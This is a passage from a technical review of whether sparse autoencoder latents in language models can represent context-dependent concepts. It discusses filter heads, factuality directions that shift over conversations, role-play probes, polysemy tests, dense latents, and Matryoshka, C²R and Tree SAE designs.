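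An SAE at the token just before the answer has more information available. Before the filter heads act, the activation there must contain the criterion, since the heads compute their queries from it. The criterion also seems compact, because transferring only selected components of the filter heads' query-key matrices still gave a score of 0.766 on object types. A dictionary might therefore have a latent for "looking for a fruit", or several for different parts of a goal. But such a latent would have the same value whichever items were on the list, so it could not distinguish the album from the bottle.

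After the filter heads act, the same token also contains information about the result. When Sharma and colleagues transferred the heads' outputs between prompts that listed the same items in a different order, both the item the original prompt had selected and the item now in its old position became more likely answers. They call these results somewhat inconclusive, but the heads may write both the selected item's identity and its position in the list. An SAE could represent this with latents for "photo album" and "second item". The "photo album" latent would activate when the goal involved a fire, and the "water bottle" latent when it involved a hike. A person could read the members from the active latents, but no fixed set of latents would represent membership.

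Training an SAE on the queries or keys themselves would probably not help much either. The queries contain criteria and the keys contain properties, but membership depends on how well the two match. That match appears in the attention weights, each of which is a number for a pair of tokens and not part of any one token's activation.

### Task representations that appear only when needed

A model may be able to use the goal itself only at certain tokens. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied prompts that show a task through question-and-answer pairs, mainly in three Gemma 3 models. They copied the activation at the colon just before an answer over the one at the same place in a prompt without examples. This often made the model perform the task, as earlier work on task vectors had found. Activations taken after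 more examples worked better for 12 of the 14 simple tasks.

They then tried the same thing with other tokens that appear in every question-and-answer pair, such as "Q", "A" and the line break. Copying their activations to the matching tokens hardly ever made the model perform the task. Yet a linear probe on the same tokens identified the prompt's task almost perfectly. Its accuracy stayed high among tasks that shared a vocabulary, so it was not just recognising the kinds of words in each task.

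When one prompt combined different tasks, the activation at the colon usually supported only the first task. The model represented later tasks at the commas before their answers, but copying the activations at those commas alone didn't fully restore those tasks.

An SAE latent can therefore reliably indicate the current goal at a token where changing the latent would have no effect. A researcher might turn off a "save things from a fire" latent near the start of a prompt, see no effect, and conclude that the model didn't use the goal, when it used a version that forms just before the answer. She would need to repeat the test at later tokens.

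The experiment can't show that a goal is inactive everywhere else, because the researchers copied only one token at one layer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may depend on representations spread across several tokens or layers. The two tasks that transferred poorly were counting colours and counting fruit. In the experiments on images and on filter heads, the interventions also had less effect on counting than on most other tasks. Perhaps models count by keeping some kind of running total, which would require neither a portable criterion nor a mark on each item.

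### Whether a concept has to be a feature

In the LessWrong essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) questions the assumption that a model must have a feature for everything it can be said to know. Smith was on Google DeepMind's interpretability team and worked on SAEs. He accepts that models represent many things as directions, but he doubts the stronger claim that all of a model's computation works through such directions, each with a meaning that people can understand in isolation. If that were true, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

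His main argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation. Suppose a chess program prefers one move to another after searching 200 moves ahead. Some variable must record the choice, but no part of the program may represent why the move is better, because the reason lies in the whole search. Adding an inner representation doesn't always explain a decision. A player who pictures the board to choose a move still has to choose a move on the pictured board. At some point the system must do the right thing without consulting another representation.

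Smith concludes that circuits may be more fundamental than features, with features as an occasional byproduct. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that he should have been more confident and called the strong hypothesis wrong. He still considered SAEs useful for exploration.

Filter heads support part of Smith's argument, because they show that a model can sort items correctly without storing the result on the items. But they are much easier to understand than a deep search, since the query contains the criterion and the keys contain the properties, and researchers can move either one and predict the effect. The same model also stores the result when the question comes first. So the lack of a membership latent is poor evidence that a model lacks the concept, but Smith's argument doesn't establish how often the latent will be missing.

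He also argues that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it. In small Pythia language models, he found latents that, within a particular circuit, seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. The texts that activated them most strongly suggested a narrower meaning. Someone who named these latents from those texts alone would have missed their role in the circuit, and the same method could miss a latent's role in sorting items.

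Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, raises a different problem, which is that a list of active concepts doesn't settle which propositions a system represents. "Photo album" and "fits the goal" are concepts, but "the photo album fits the goal" is a proposition, which can be true or false. For example, if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might represent an instruction to kill humans or one not to. Chalmers thinks SAEs are better suited to concepts and could not possibly have a unit for every proposition.

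He suggests that researchers might combine SAEs with methods that detect binding, meaning which concepts go together. He cites Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained one probe to recognise names and another to recognise countries. They then used a third method to detect which name went with which country, so they could read off that Greg lives in Italy.

This problem is less serious when the flag is on the item's own token. If a "member" latent fires at "album" and not at "bottle", its position shows which item it applies to. The problem returns at the answer token, where a single activation may represent the fire, the album and the bottle without indicating which object belongs with the goal. When the question comes last, researchers have to look at tokens like the answer token.

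Chalmers also separates a proposition from the attitude a system takes to it, such as believing it or wanting it to be true. A latent for saving things from a fire might activate because the model is helping someone do that, or because it is reading a story about someone who did. We would expect the model to sort a list by that goal only in the first case.

### Describing the comparison with latents

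Defenders of SAEs can reply that a dictionary doesn't need a latent for membership if its latents can describe how the model computes it. Researchers would then use latents as parts of a circuit, as Kamath and colleagues did when they split an attention score into contributions from pairs of latents. In the fire example, an important pair might be a latent for "looking for something irreplaceable" at the answer token and a latent for "irreplaceable" at the album.

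Computing membership on demand could avoid the need for a separate latent for every pair of goal and item. Suppose a dictionary has 50 latents for properties of items and 50 matching latents for criteria. If each goal is a mixture of these criteria, the same 50 pairs can be used for any number of goals, including one that never appeared in the training data, such as choosing items for a time capsule.

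Some evidence suggests that criteria can combine in this way. When Sharma and colleagues added a query for fruit to a query for vehicles, the model chose an item that was either a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases. They added whole queries rather than SAE latents, and both criteria were simple categories. Choosing what to pack for a hike would require combining several properties and perhaps trading them off.

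Several recent methods look for the parts of such a circuit. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses a model's weights to estimate how each latent would affect attention in the next layer. It calls a latent a query specialist if it concentrates attention on a few other latents, and a key hub if some of the latents at the query position attend to it strongly. A criterion might appear as a query specialist and a general membership flag as a key hub. Because the method uses weights, it could suggest candidates without a labelled list of members, but researchers would need to run the model on actual prompts to see which items those candidates pick out.

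*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) breaks an attention head's inputs and output into features, and aims to describe the output features by rules. Rules seem a natural format for membership, as in "if the goal is a fire and the item is irreplaceable, attend to the item". *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds features shared by queries and keys without an SAE, a probe or any training. If methods like this work well on concepts whose members change, SAE latents may be convenient for labelling the circuit but not necessary.

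An ordinary model spreads its attention over many heads and tokens, which makes its circuits large and harder to study in practice. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes circuits smaller by training a model further so that most of its attention connections are exactly zero. In the sparse version of GPT-2, 90% of the measured influence on an answer came from 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original.

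In one example, the paper traced the answer "small" to a cluster of features for "opposite", another for "large" and a third for words in brackets. It measured how these features affected both the query and the key, so the graph shows how the model combined an instruction with a word. Combining a goal with an item would need a similar structure. But this is only one example, and the extra training may have changed how the model does the task.

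Even a good circuit can leave much of the computation unexplained, as Kamath and colleagues' circuit for their World War II question did. A dictionary can also have latents for "irreplaceable" and "fire" while the attention heads compare the two concepts along a direction neither latent represents well.

A circuit like this doesn't meet the definition of capture used so far, because no fixed set of latents marks the members. But researchers could apply the same three requirements to pairs of latents. They could choose pairs using prompts about fires and hikes, use those pairs to predict which items the model would select for a garage sale, and remove the pairs' contribution to attention to see whether the model's choices change. The filter-head experiments passed a similar test with whole queries, when heads chosen using types of object also found people by profession.

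## Does a direction keep its meaning when the context changes?

Researchers need a latent to mean the same thing in every prompt, whether they use it to mark items or as part of a circuit. If it stands for "irreplaceable" in prompts about fires and for something else in prompts about hikes, someone who named it from the fire prompts will misread it in the hike prompts. But a latent can also keep its meaning while activating on different items in different prompts, as a membership flag must. The two cases are easy to confuse because in both, an item activates the latent in one context but not in another.

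### A factuality direction that flips

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, describe a direction along which true answers score higher than false ones at the start of a conversation and lower by the end. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and wrote yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with "yes" correct for half of them. They gave the model each question twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no", and recorded the activation at the answer. They then fitted a linear probe with logistic regression to find the direction that best separated factual answers from non-factual ones.

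If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, the margin score is

margin = sum over questions of [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

A positive margin means the probe tends to score true answers above false ones, and a negative margin means the opposite. Both answers follow the same context, so anything the context adds equally to both scores cancels out.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers. By the end of this prompt, the margin on new science questions was negative. A direction for ethical answers flipped in the same way. But the model's own accuracy on general facts had fallen from 99.0% to 11.8%, so the probe might only have found a direction for whichever answer the prompt called for. To rule this out, they refitted the probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, always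 labelling the real facts as true. A direction that only follows the answer the prompt calls for can't fit both halves of that training set.

They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The refitted margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). Gemma's accuracy changed in much the same way.

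| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The flip also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. It was somewhat weaker in the 12B model, and the 4B model showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations because each one needs its own set of questions.

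### A new meaning or a new extension

Lampinen and colleagues see these flips as a problem for SAEs, since people who interpret latents usually assume that each one keeps its meaning throughout a text. Lubana and colleagues had raised a similar concern about treating tokens as independent. But Lampinen and colleagues did not test an SAE in either their main experiments or their appendix. They found their directions with logistic regression and, in one follow-up, with an unsupervised search for directions that treat "yes" and "no" consistently.

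The results also fit an interpretation much more favorable to SAEs. The direction may always mean "correct for the role being played", with the conversation changing only which answers are correct for that role. The direction would then be a membership flag, with a fixed meaning that applies to different answers in different conversations.

The stable results on generic questions support this reading. After the chakras conversation, the direction ranked false answers about chakras above true ones but still ranked true answers about sound above false ones. This fits a character who believes in chakras but holds ordinary views about physics. If the direction had simply reversed its meaning, the ranking should have reversed for every question.

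The direction also followed changes of role within a conversation. In a script where two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the model switched sides. After the chakras conversation, adding an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin on chakras partway back towards the truth.

Openly fictional stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues had the user ask for a science fiction story and put the story in the model's reply. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, with the same name as the tested model, changed it more. The stories contain claims as strange as those in the conversations, but the replies present them as fiction rather than as the model's own claims.

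The refitted direction might track what the speaker believes. This would explain why it still favours true answers on opposite day, when the role calls for false ones, because a person playing the game knows the right answer and says the reverse. It would also explain the chakra result, because a believer in chakras means what he says. The refit may therefore not count against the role-play reading, as it first seems to, but no one has tested this explanation directly.

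A third possibility is that the model has one direction for the facts and another for what its current character believes. The two would give the same answers to ordinary science questions, so a probe trained on those questions could learn a mixture of both. In a conversation about chakras, the two would differ and the probe would flip, even though neither direction had changed its meaning. An SAE might have separate latents for the two. To find out, a researcher could collect the latents that respond more to true answers than to false ones in an empty prompt, then check whether each still does after the conversation.

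The steering experiment is harder to reconcile with a fixed meaning. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new direction at the token just before the answer, where it predicted whether "yes" was the right answer. Adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to the questions about chakras in an empty prompt, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakras conversation. If the direction meant "yes is correct for this role", it should have favoured "yes" both times. However, steering on the consciousness questions had similar effects with and without the conversation, so the reversal appeared in only one of the two conversations. The experiment also used a different direction from the main experiments, so it doesn't show that the factuality direction changed its meaning.

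### Roles that barely move the truth direction

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that a role changes a model's statements much more than it changes the model's representation of truth. They studied 15 personas, ten of them historical figures and five of them general types from the same eras. For each persona, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

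This is a good way to separate the two readings. A direction for plain truth should give both kinds of statement a low score whatever the role, while a direction for "true according to this character" should give a higher score to the statements the character would believe.

In tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, the truth direction responded to the role the model was given, but far too weakly to make a persona's false beliefs score like true statements. They put probe scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on answers written in character raised the score of the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements that were both true and believed at the time. The researchers conclude that prompts, examples and this kind of fine-tuning change what the model says with little change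 in its representation of truth. Still, with a role prompt, the probe scored false statements the persona would have believed higher than other false statements for all 15 personas.

It is unclear why Lampinen and colleagues found a complete flip where Sturgeon and colleagues found a small shift. The two teams used different models, and Lampinen's conversations had the model assert the disputed claims over several turns, whereas a role prompt mostly describes who the character is. The position of the statements probably isn't the reason, because Sturgeon and colleagues usually put them in the user's turn and their results hardly changed when they put them in the model's turn instead. Testing the conversations and the role prompts with the same model and probe could settle this.

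Stating a falsehood in the prompt also doesn't seem to be enough to make a model treat it as true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measures how strongly a model's activations decode into words about falsity just after it has read a supposed fact. The score was 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones, so the model still represented the false ones as false. After further training to make the model accept facts stated in the prompt, the score for false facts fell to 0.013. This measure uses decoded words instead of a fitted direction, so it is only indirect evidence about directions.

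Researchers also need many more roles than two conversations can provide. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) offers a dataset of 15 personas that deny basic facts, with about 100 questions for each and answers from Gemma 3 27B. Though built to test lie detectors, the dataset would also suit a test of SAE latents. If one latent responded more strongly to each persona's answers than to the factual ones, even for personas not used to select it, that would be strong evidence that its meaning stays fixed while its extension changes.

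### Words with several senses

SAE latents do respond to context in the easier case of words with several fixed meanings. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half the pairs, the word means the same thing in both sentences, as "space" does in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". In the other half, it has two different meanings, as when one sentence is about astronauts in outer space.

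The test identifies the latent that fires most strongly on the shared word. A good SAE should have the same top latent when the word's meaning is the same and a different one when it differs. For "space" in GPT-2 small, the top latent in the sentence about astronauts favoured words like "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". In the sentence about teeth, the top latent favoured "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated".

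From about the sixth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, words with different meanings more often had different top latents. SAEs trained on attention output also separated meanings more often than those trained on the residual stream or feed-forward blocks, which makes sense because attention brings in the surrounding words. But an SAE whose latents fire at random gets an almost perfect score on this measure, since its top latent nearly always changes. The attention SAEs did worse on the F1 score, which also measures whether words with the same meaning share a top latent.

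Accuracy rose with dictionary width, up to about 64 latents for each number in the activation. ReLU SAEs were the most accurate, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. That ranking may not apply to commonly used TopK SAEs, because those tested had between 96 and 384 active latents for activations of only 768 numbers. Minegishi and colleagues also point out that the strongest latent may be unrelated to the word's meaning.

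For shifting concepts, a test like this would reward the wrong behaviour. If "album" had one top latent in a prompt about a fire and another in a prompt about a hike, the SAE would pass, even if it had only learned a lookup table of goals and items. Success with "space" shows that context can select among latents with fixed meanings, but it is little evidence about whether any one latent applies to different items in different contexts.

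### Latents that follow the topic

The topic-tracking latents that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B, which they call context-binding latents, come closer to this. They belong to a larger group called dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. Dense latents seem to reflect something in the model, though some researchers had suspected they were accidents of SAE training. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of all the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, the new SAE had very few dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect.

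Most dense latents come in opposed pairs. Sun and colleagues measured this for each latent i by comparing it with every other latent j and taking the largest value of

cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where e is a latent's encoder row and d is its decoder direction. If another latent points the opposite way in both, each cosine is close to −1 and the product is close to 1. There is a simple reason for an SAE to learn such pairs. Its latent values can't be negative, so it needs two latents to represent a model direction that can take both positive and negative values.

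The researchers noticed the context-binding pairs because some dense latents in the middle layers stayed on for long stretches of text. They gave a language model five passages that activated one of these latents and asked what the passages had in common. The answers were specific when all five came from the same text (such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or the effects of trauma on children) and vague when they came from different texts (such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts"). On its own, this is weak evidence, because passages from one text share a topic anyway. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of any latent may overfit to a single context.

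Their steering test is more informative. They gave the model at least 400 tokens of a text and let it continue. Then they removed both latents of a pair, added one back at twice its earlier strength, and had the model continue again. A second language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the passages that had activated one latent or to those that had activated the other. They classed a pair as context-binding if, among the cases where steering changed this judgement, more than 75% changed in the intended direction. Two of the pairs they describe in detail reached 76.5% and 81.5%.

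The judge was less certain when passages came from other texts, but this is weaker evidence that a latent's meaning shifts. A continuation usually stays on the subject of its own text, so it would be hard to match with passages about something else, regardless of what the latent meant.

These latents partly meet the definition of a shifting concept, because a fixed pair of latents follows different things in different texts and changes what the model writes. "What this passage is about" is also a concept whose members change with the context. But each latent in a pair follows one of two topics in the same text, and nothing known so far determines which latent follows which topic. The first latent might follow the main subject in one text and a side issue in the next.

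This makes the pair more like an unlabelled pointer than a membership flag, because a membership flag has to mark members the same way in every text. If members of the category activated the first latent in a prompt about a fire but the second in a prompt about a hike, latents chosen using fire prompts would pick out the wrong items in the hike prompt.

A researcher could test this by giving the model many goals, each followed by a list of items, and checking whether the members always activate the same side of a pair. Since these latents tend to stay on for long stretches, they might track the goal better than they track which items are its members.

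### Irrelevant changes to the prompt

A latent chosen using one style of prompt may also behave differently when only the style changes. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) varied 1,000 prompts without changing the request. Some versions added irrelevant context or a format wrapper, and others had small changes to punctuation or wording. They then looked for latents whose values changed a lot and nearly always in the same direction.

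In all 27 SAEs tested, from eight language models, added context and wrappers caused larger recurring changes than the small edits did. The changes were also predictable. On new versions of the prompts, the selected latents moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random sets of the same size. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) likewise reports a mismatch between changes in meaning and changes in the whole set of active latents.

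These changes don't prove that any latent has a new meaning. A latent for quoted text, for example, should respond when someone puts the request in quotation marks. But the changes can cause errors for anyone who relies on a fixed set of latents. Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers on SAE latents to recognise unsafe prompts, then kept the classifiers fixed while they varied the prompts. The latents they selected contributed more than ten times as much to changes in the classifiers' scores as other latents with similar weights. This shows an effect on the classifiers, not on the language model, because the researchers didn't directly change the model's activations. Someone testing a membership latent should therefore vary the format as well as the goal, and check that only the goal changes which items activate it.

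### The same latent with different effects

A latent that fires consistently may still affect the output differently in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with three SAE designs. In each context where a latent was active, they ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without that latent. The difference between the two sets of output scores is an effect vector Δ, with one number for each possible next token.

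To see whether a latent always has the same effect, they calculated

C = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ) over all pairs of different contexts i and k

If removing the latent changes the output in the same direction every time, C is close to 1. A low C can have several causes, so they also tested whether the effects lay along one line with opposite signs, formed a few clusters, or stayed within a small number of dimensions.

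Hoang and colleagues compared two kinds of latent. Value-like latents carry a particular piece of information. The researchers found these by looking for latents that control which country the model associates with a city. Pointer-like latents support an operation whose content comes from the prompt. In one task, the model had to find an earlier copy of a random sequence of words and repeat the word that came after it. In another, it had to apply made-up rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin". The researchers selected latents that were active just before the answer on at least 90% of a task's prompts.

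Hardly any latents of either kind had one consistent effect. Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like latents with enough data did, while between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE design, had effects that varied within a few dimensions. The researchers selected pointer-like latents 239 times across all tasks and SAEs, counting a latent again if they selected it for more than one task. Of these 239, only three had one consistent effect, and another three had effects that varied within a few dimensions. The rest were diffuse or fitted none of the patterns.

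In the TopK SAE, removing nine of the pointer-like latents together reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. So a latent can be important for a task without pushing the output in any fixed direction.

A latent can have very different effects on the output in different prompts without changing its meaning. For example, a latent for "repeat the word that came next last time" should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, even though it does the same job in both.

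A membership flag would behave in much the same way. Removing it from the album in a prompt about a fire should make the model less likely to answer "album", and removing it from the bottle in a prompt about a hike should make "bottle" less likely. Because these effects concern different words, their cosine could be close to zero even if the flag meant "fits the current goal" both times. A latent whose removal always made "album" less likely would have a more consistent effect, but it would represent albums rather than membership. To test whether a membership latent keeps its meaning, researchers should therefore measure whether removing it makes the model leave out whichever item it was on.

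## Do active latents combine as parts, and do hierarchical or compositional dictionaries help?

If no single latent represents membership, a combination of latents might. In a prompt about a fire, the latents active at "album" could include one for fires and another for irreplaceable things. A researcher could write a rule such as "fires and irreplaceable, or hikes and useful outdoors". This rule can succeed where a single latent fails, because it checks which latents are active together instead of comparing one sum with a threshold. But it only works if the latent for irreplaceable things is active on the album whatever else the prompt mentions. Active latents would have to combine as parts, so that adding to a description adds latents without removing those already active.

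Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak tested this assumption in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They first used artificial activations made by adding known directions together. For each pair of features, they compared the latents active when both features were present with the combined set of latents active for each feature alone. In SAEs that were wide enough, the two sets usually overlapped by 80% or more. So SAE latents can act as parts when the activations are sums of independent parts. Results were much worse on activations from language models.

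### Active sets and human categories

The researchers first repeated a study by Shani and colleagues (2026), *From Tokens to Thoughts*, which asked whether models group words as people do. The study used data from classic psychology experiments in which people rated how typical items are of a category, such as how typical a robin or a penguin is of birds. Shani and colleagues compared words by the cosine similarity of the models' vectors. These similarities broadly matched the boundaries between categories but mostly did not reflect typicality.

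Bolik and colleagues measured similarity by shared latents instead. They put each word into the sentence "This is a …", collected the latents that fired on it, and calculated

J = (number of latents active on both words) / (number active on either word)

They then clustered the words by similarity and compared the clusters with the human categories. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. The table gives each model's score at the best layer with its best available SAE.

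| Model | Cosine similarity of activations | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.463 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.470 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.466 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.461 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.444 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.304 | 0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.297 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 |

Active latents did slightly better in the three largest Gemma models and worse in the other five models. Even the small gains overstate how well the SAEs did, because each Gemma model had six SAEs to choose from.

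To test typicality, the researchers ranked the members of each category by how many latents they shared with the category's name, such as "robin" with "bird". For most categories, the correlation with the human ranking was close to zero. The latent-based rankings agreed much better with rankings from the model's own activations.

This isn't strong evidence against SAEs. Cosine similarity of the activations also failed to match human typicality, so there may have been little for an SAE to reveal. The overlap measure ignores how strongly a latent fires. If a "bird" latent fires strongly on "robin" and weakly on "penguin", it represents typicality well, but the measure treats the two words alike. Birds are also an easier case than things to save from a fire, because the same animals count as birds whatever the goal.

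### Adding adjectives to a noun

Another experiment in the same paper tests more directly whether latents act as parts. A shovel doesn't become less of a shovel by being yellow, so the latents that fire on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" should also fire on it in "This is a yellow shovel". The researchers built 200 sequences that start with a noun and add up to five adjectives, one at a time. At the noun, they calculated

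R = (latents active on the bare noun but not after adding adjectives) / (latents active on the bare noun)

If latents acted as parts, R would be close to 0, but it was typically between 0.2 and 0.6. It rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the model. In deep layers, a single adjective turned off about half of the noun's latents. Each additional adjective usually turned off fewer than the first.

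Losses of this size would make a rule that needs several latents at once much less reliable. If each latent had a 60% chance of staying on, independently of the others, a rule that needs three particular latents would work about 22% of the time.

The researchers applied the same SAE to activations from earlier layers to find out what had happened to the lost latents. In Gemma 3 270M, up to roughly 60% of the lost latents had been active in earlier layers, and the share was highest for those lost in the middle layers. Most of these had been active on the noun itself, so the model had often represented the information there before the SAE stopped detecting it. These figures are rough because an SAE trained on one layer may not work accurately on another.

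The researchers also looked at each lost latent's score before the activation function set it to zero. A strongly negative score would suggest that something in the activation opposes the latent. A score near zero means only that the activation no longer points much in the latent's direction. Among the lost latents that had been active earlier, about 80% were near zero at the noun in Gemma 3 270M. In Mistral 7B, almost all of these latents had negative scores, while in GPT-2 small neither group was large. For the Gemma SAEs, "near zero" also included any score up to the latent's firing threshold, so some of these latents may have barely missed firing, even though they count as completely lost in R.

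Bolik and colleagues doubt that the main cause is absorption, in which a latent for "yellow shovel" takes over from the one for "shovel". Their Gemma SAEs were all Matryoshka SAEs, a design that reduces absorption, yet they lost latents in much the same way as other SAEs. But the other SAEs were trained on other models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. To test whether interference between latents could be responsible, they also added random mixtures of decoder directions to the noun's activation. This turned off a similar share of latents in some layers, but it didn't reproduce the rise with depth.

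Part of the loss may be harmless. Some latents active on "shovel" probably respond to the surrounding words, such as one for a noun directly after "a". That latent should turn off when "yellow" comes between them, which might explain why the first adjective had the largest effect. The lost latents were slightly harder to describe automatically than those that stayed on, but the researchers didn't report how many were about shovels. A stricter test would be to choose latents for a shovel's lasting properties in advance and check whether they stay on.

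TopK SAEs can't pass the adjective test because they fix the number of active latents, so each new one must replace an old one. An adjective is also a different kind of change from a new goal. Someone could adapt the test to goals by mentioning the album after a line about a fire in one prompt and after a line about a hike in another. Latents for what the album is should stay on in both prompts, and latents for whether it fits the goal should change.

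### Keeping general latents whole

Several designs try to stop specific latents from taking over the work of general ones. Bussmann and colleagues (2025) introduced the Matryoshka SAE, which arranges its latents in nested groups. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the groups might be the first 2,048, the first 8,192 and so on, up to the whole dictionary. Each group has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it. With ReLU latents, training minimises

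L = sum over groups k of [‖x − x̂ₖ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_mₖ)]

where mₖ is the number of latents in group k and x̂ₖ is the reconstruction from those latents alone. The early latents belong to every group, so they tend to learn broad, common features. Later ones can add detail.

The example of the album and the fire shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the early group has a latent for the membership flag v, and the full dictionary also has a latent for "fire and album". If λ is 0.1, merging the flag into that later latent would lower the loss for the full reconstruction by about 0.07, so an ordinary SAE would merge them. In a Matryoshka SAE, merging would also raise the early group's loss by about 0.90, because that group would then miss v on the album. Keeping the flag separate therefore gives a much lower total loss.

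But the early group first has to learn the flag. It probably would in the earlier example with 50 goals and 40 items, because half of the activations contain the flag and no single goal or item is nearly as common. In ordinary text, a flag for "fits the current goal" may be too rare or too weak for the early group to learn.

Jin and colleagues take a different approach with C²R, which adds a penalty calculated across a batch of activations. Suppose that a general feature is present in ten activations and a specific feature in one of them, each with strength 1. With separate latents, the ordinary sparsity penalty is 10 + 1 = 11. If the specific latent completely absorbs the general one in that activation, the penalty falls to 9 + √2, or about 10.41. C²R squares each latent's values, adds them up across the batch and takes the square root. The total across latents is then √10 + 1, or about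 4.16, when they are separate and √9 + √2, or about 4.41, after absorption, so keeping them separate now has the lower penalty.

C²R applies this penalty only between each latent and the one whose decoder direction is most similar, because applying it to every pair would push unrelated features together. It multiplies the penalty by the squared cosine between the two directions, so a pair at right angles has no penalty.

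If the model does have a membership flag, v, this penalty should help keep it in a single latent. In a dictionary with one latent for each pairing of goal and item, the latents for "album in a fire" and "passport in a fire" would share both the fire and v, so their cosine similarity would be 2/3 and the penalty would apply. It would not apply to separate latents for the goal, the items and the flag.

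Jin and colleagues compared several designs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, training each SAE five times with an average of 100 active latents. All four designs in the table are based on BatchTopK. OrtSAE, from Korznikov and colleagues (2025), directly penalises similar decoder directions. The last column shows how well the model's output is preserved when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, where 1 is perfect.

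| Design | Absorption rate | Output preserved |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.9628 |

Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption the most, with slightly worse reconstruction. Jin and colleagues consider the worse reconstruction an important drawback, but at layer 20 of the same model the Matryoshka SAE tied with C²R for the best output score. C²R's lead over OrtSAE on absorption is uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap. When latents were turned off to remove a misleading correlation, Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.117, C²R 0.105 and BatchTopK 0.035. Cleaner latents may therefore be more useful for changing behaviour as well as for description.

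C²R slightly increases training time, and Jin and colleagues warn that it may suppress distinct features whose directions overlap. The features for fires and floods could well be an example. All the absorption rates come from the first-letter task, where a word's category doesn't change with the prompt, since "short" always starts with S.

### Building a tree into the dictionary

Matryoshka SAEs encourage general latents but don't record which specific latents belong under which general one. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, built these links into the dictionary. Every latent either has a parent or sits at the top of the tree, and a child can fire only when its parent does:

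child's final value = child's own value if the parent is active, and 0 otherwise

The latents are arranged in levels. Training optimizes the top level to reconstruct the activation alone, then the top two levels together, and so on. This pushes a parent to represent the broad direction that its children refine. Training also moves children that never fire to parents whose activations still have large reconstruction errors.

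Earlier researchers treated one latent as the parent of another if it was active nearly every time the other was, a condition that Cao and colleagues call activation coverage. Cao and colleagues show that this isn't enough. In their example, one latent fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also fired weakly whenever a second latent fired on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The second latent therefore counted as a child of the first, although the two had no meaningful connection.

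They therefore added a second condition, that the decoder directions of both parent and child align with the direction of the concept the child represents. They found this direction by training a linear probe for each child. The same caution applies to anyone who builds a rule out of active latents, since latents can fire together without being parts of one concept.

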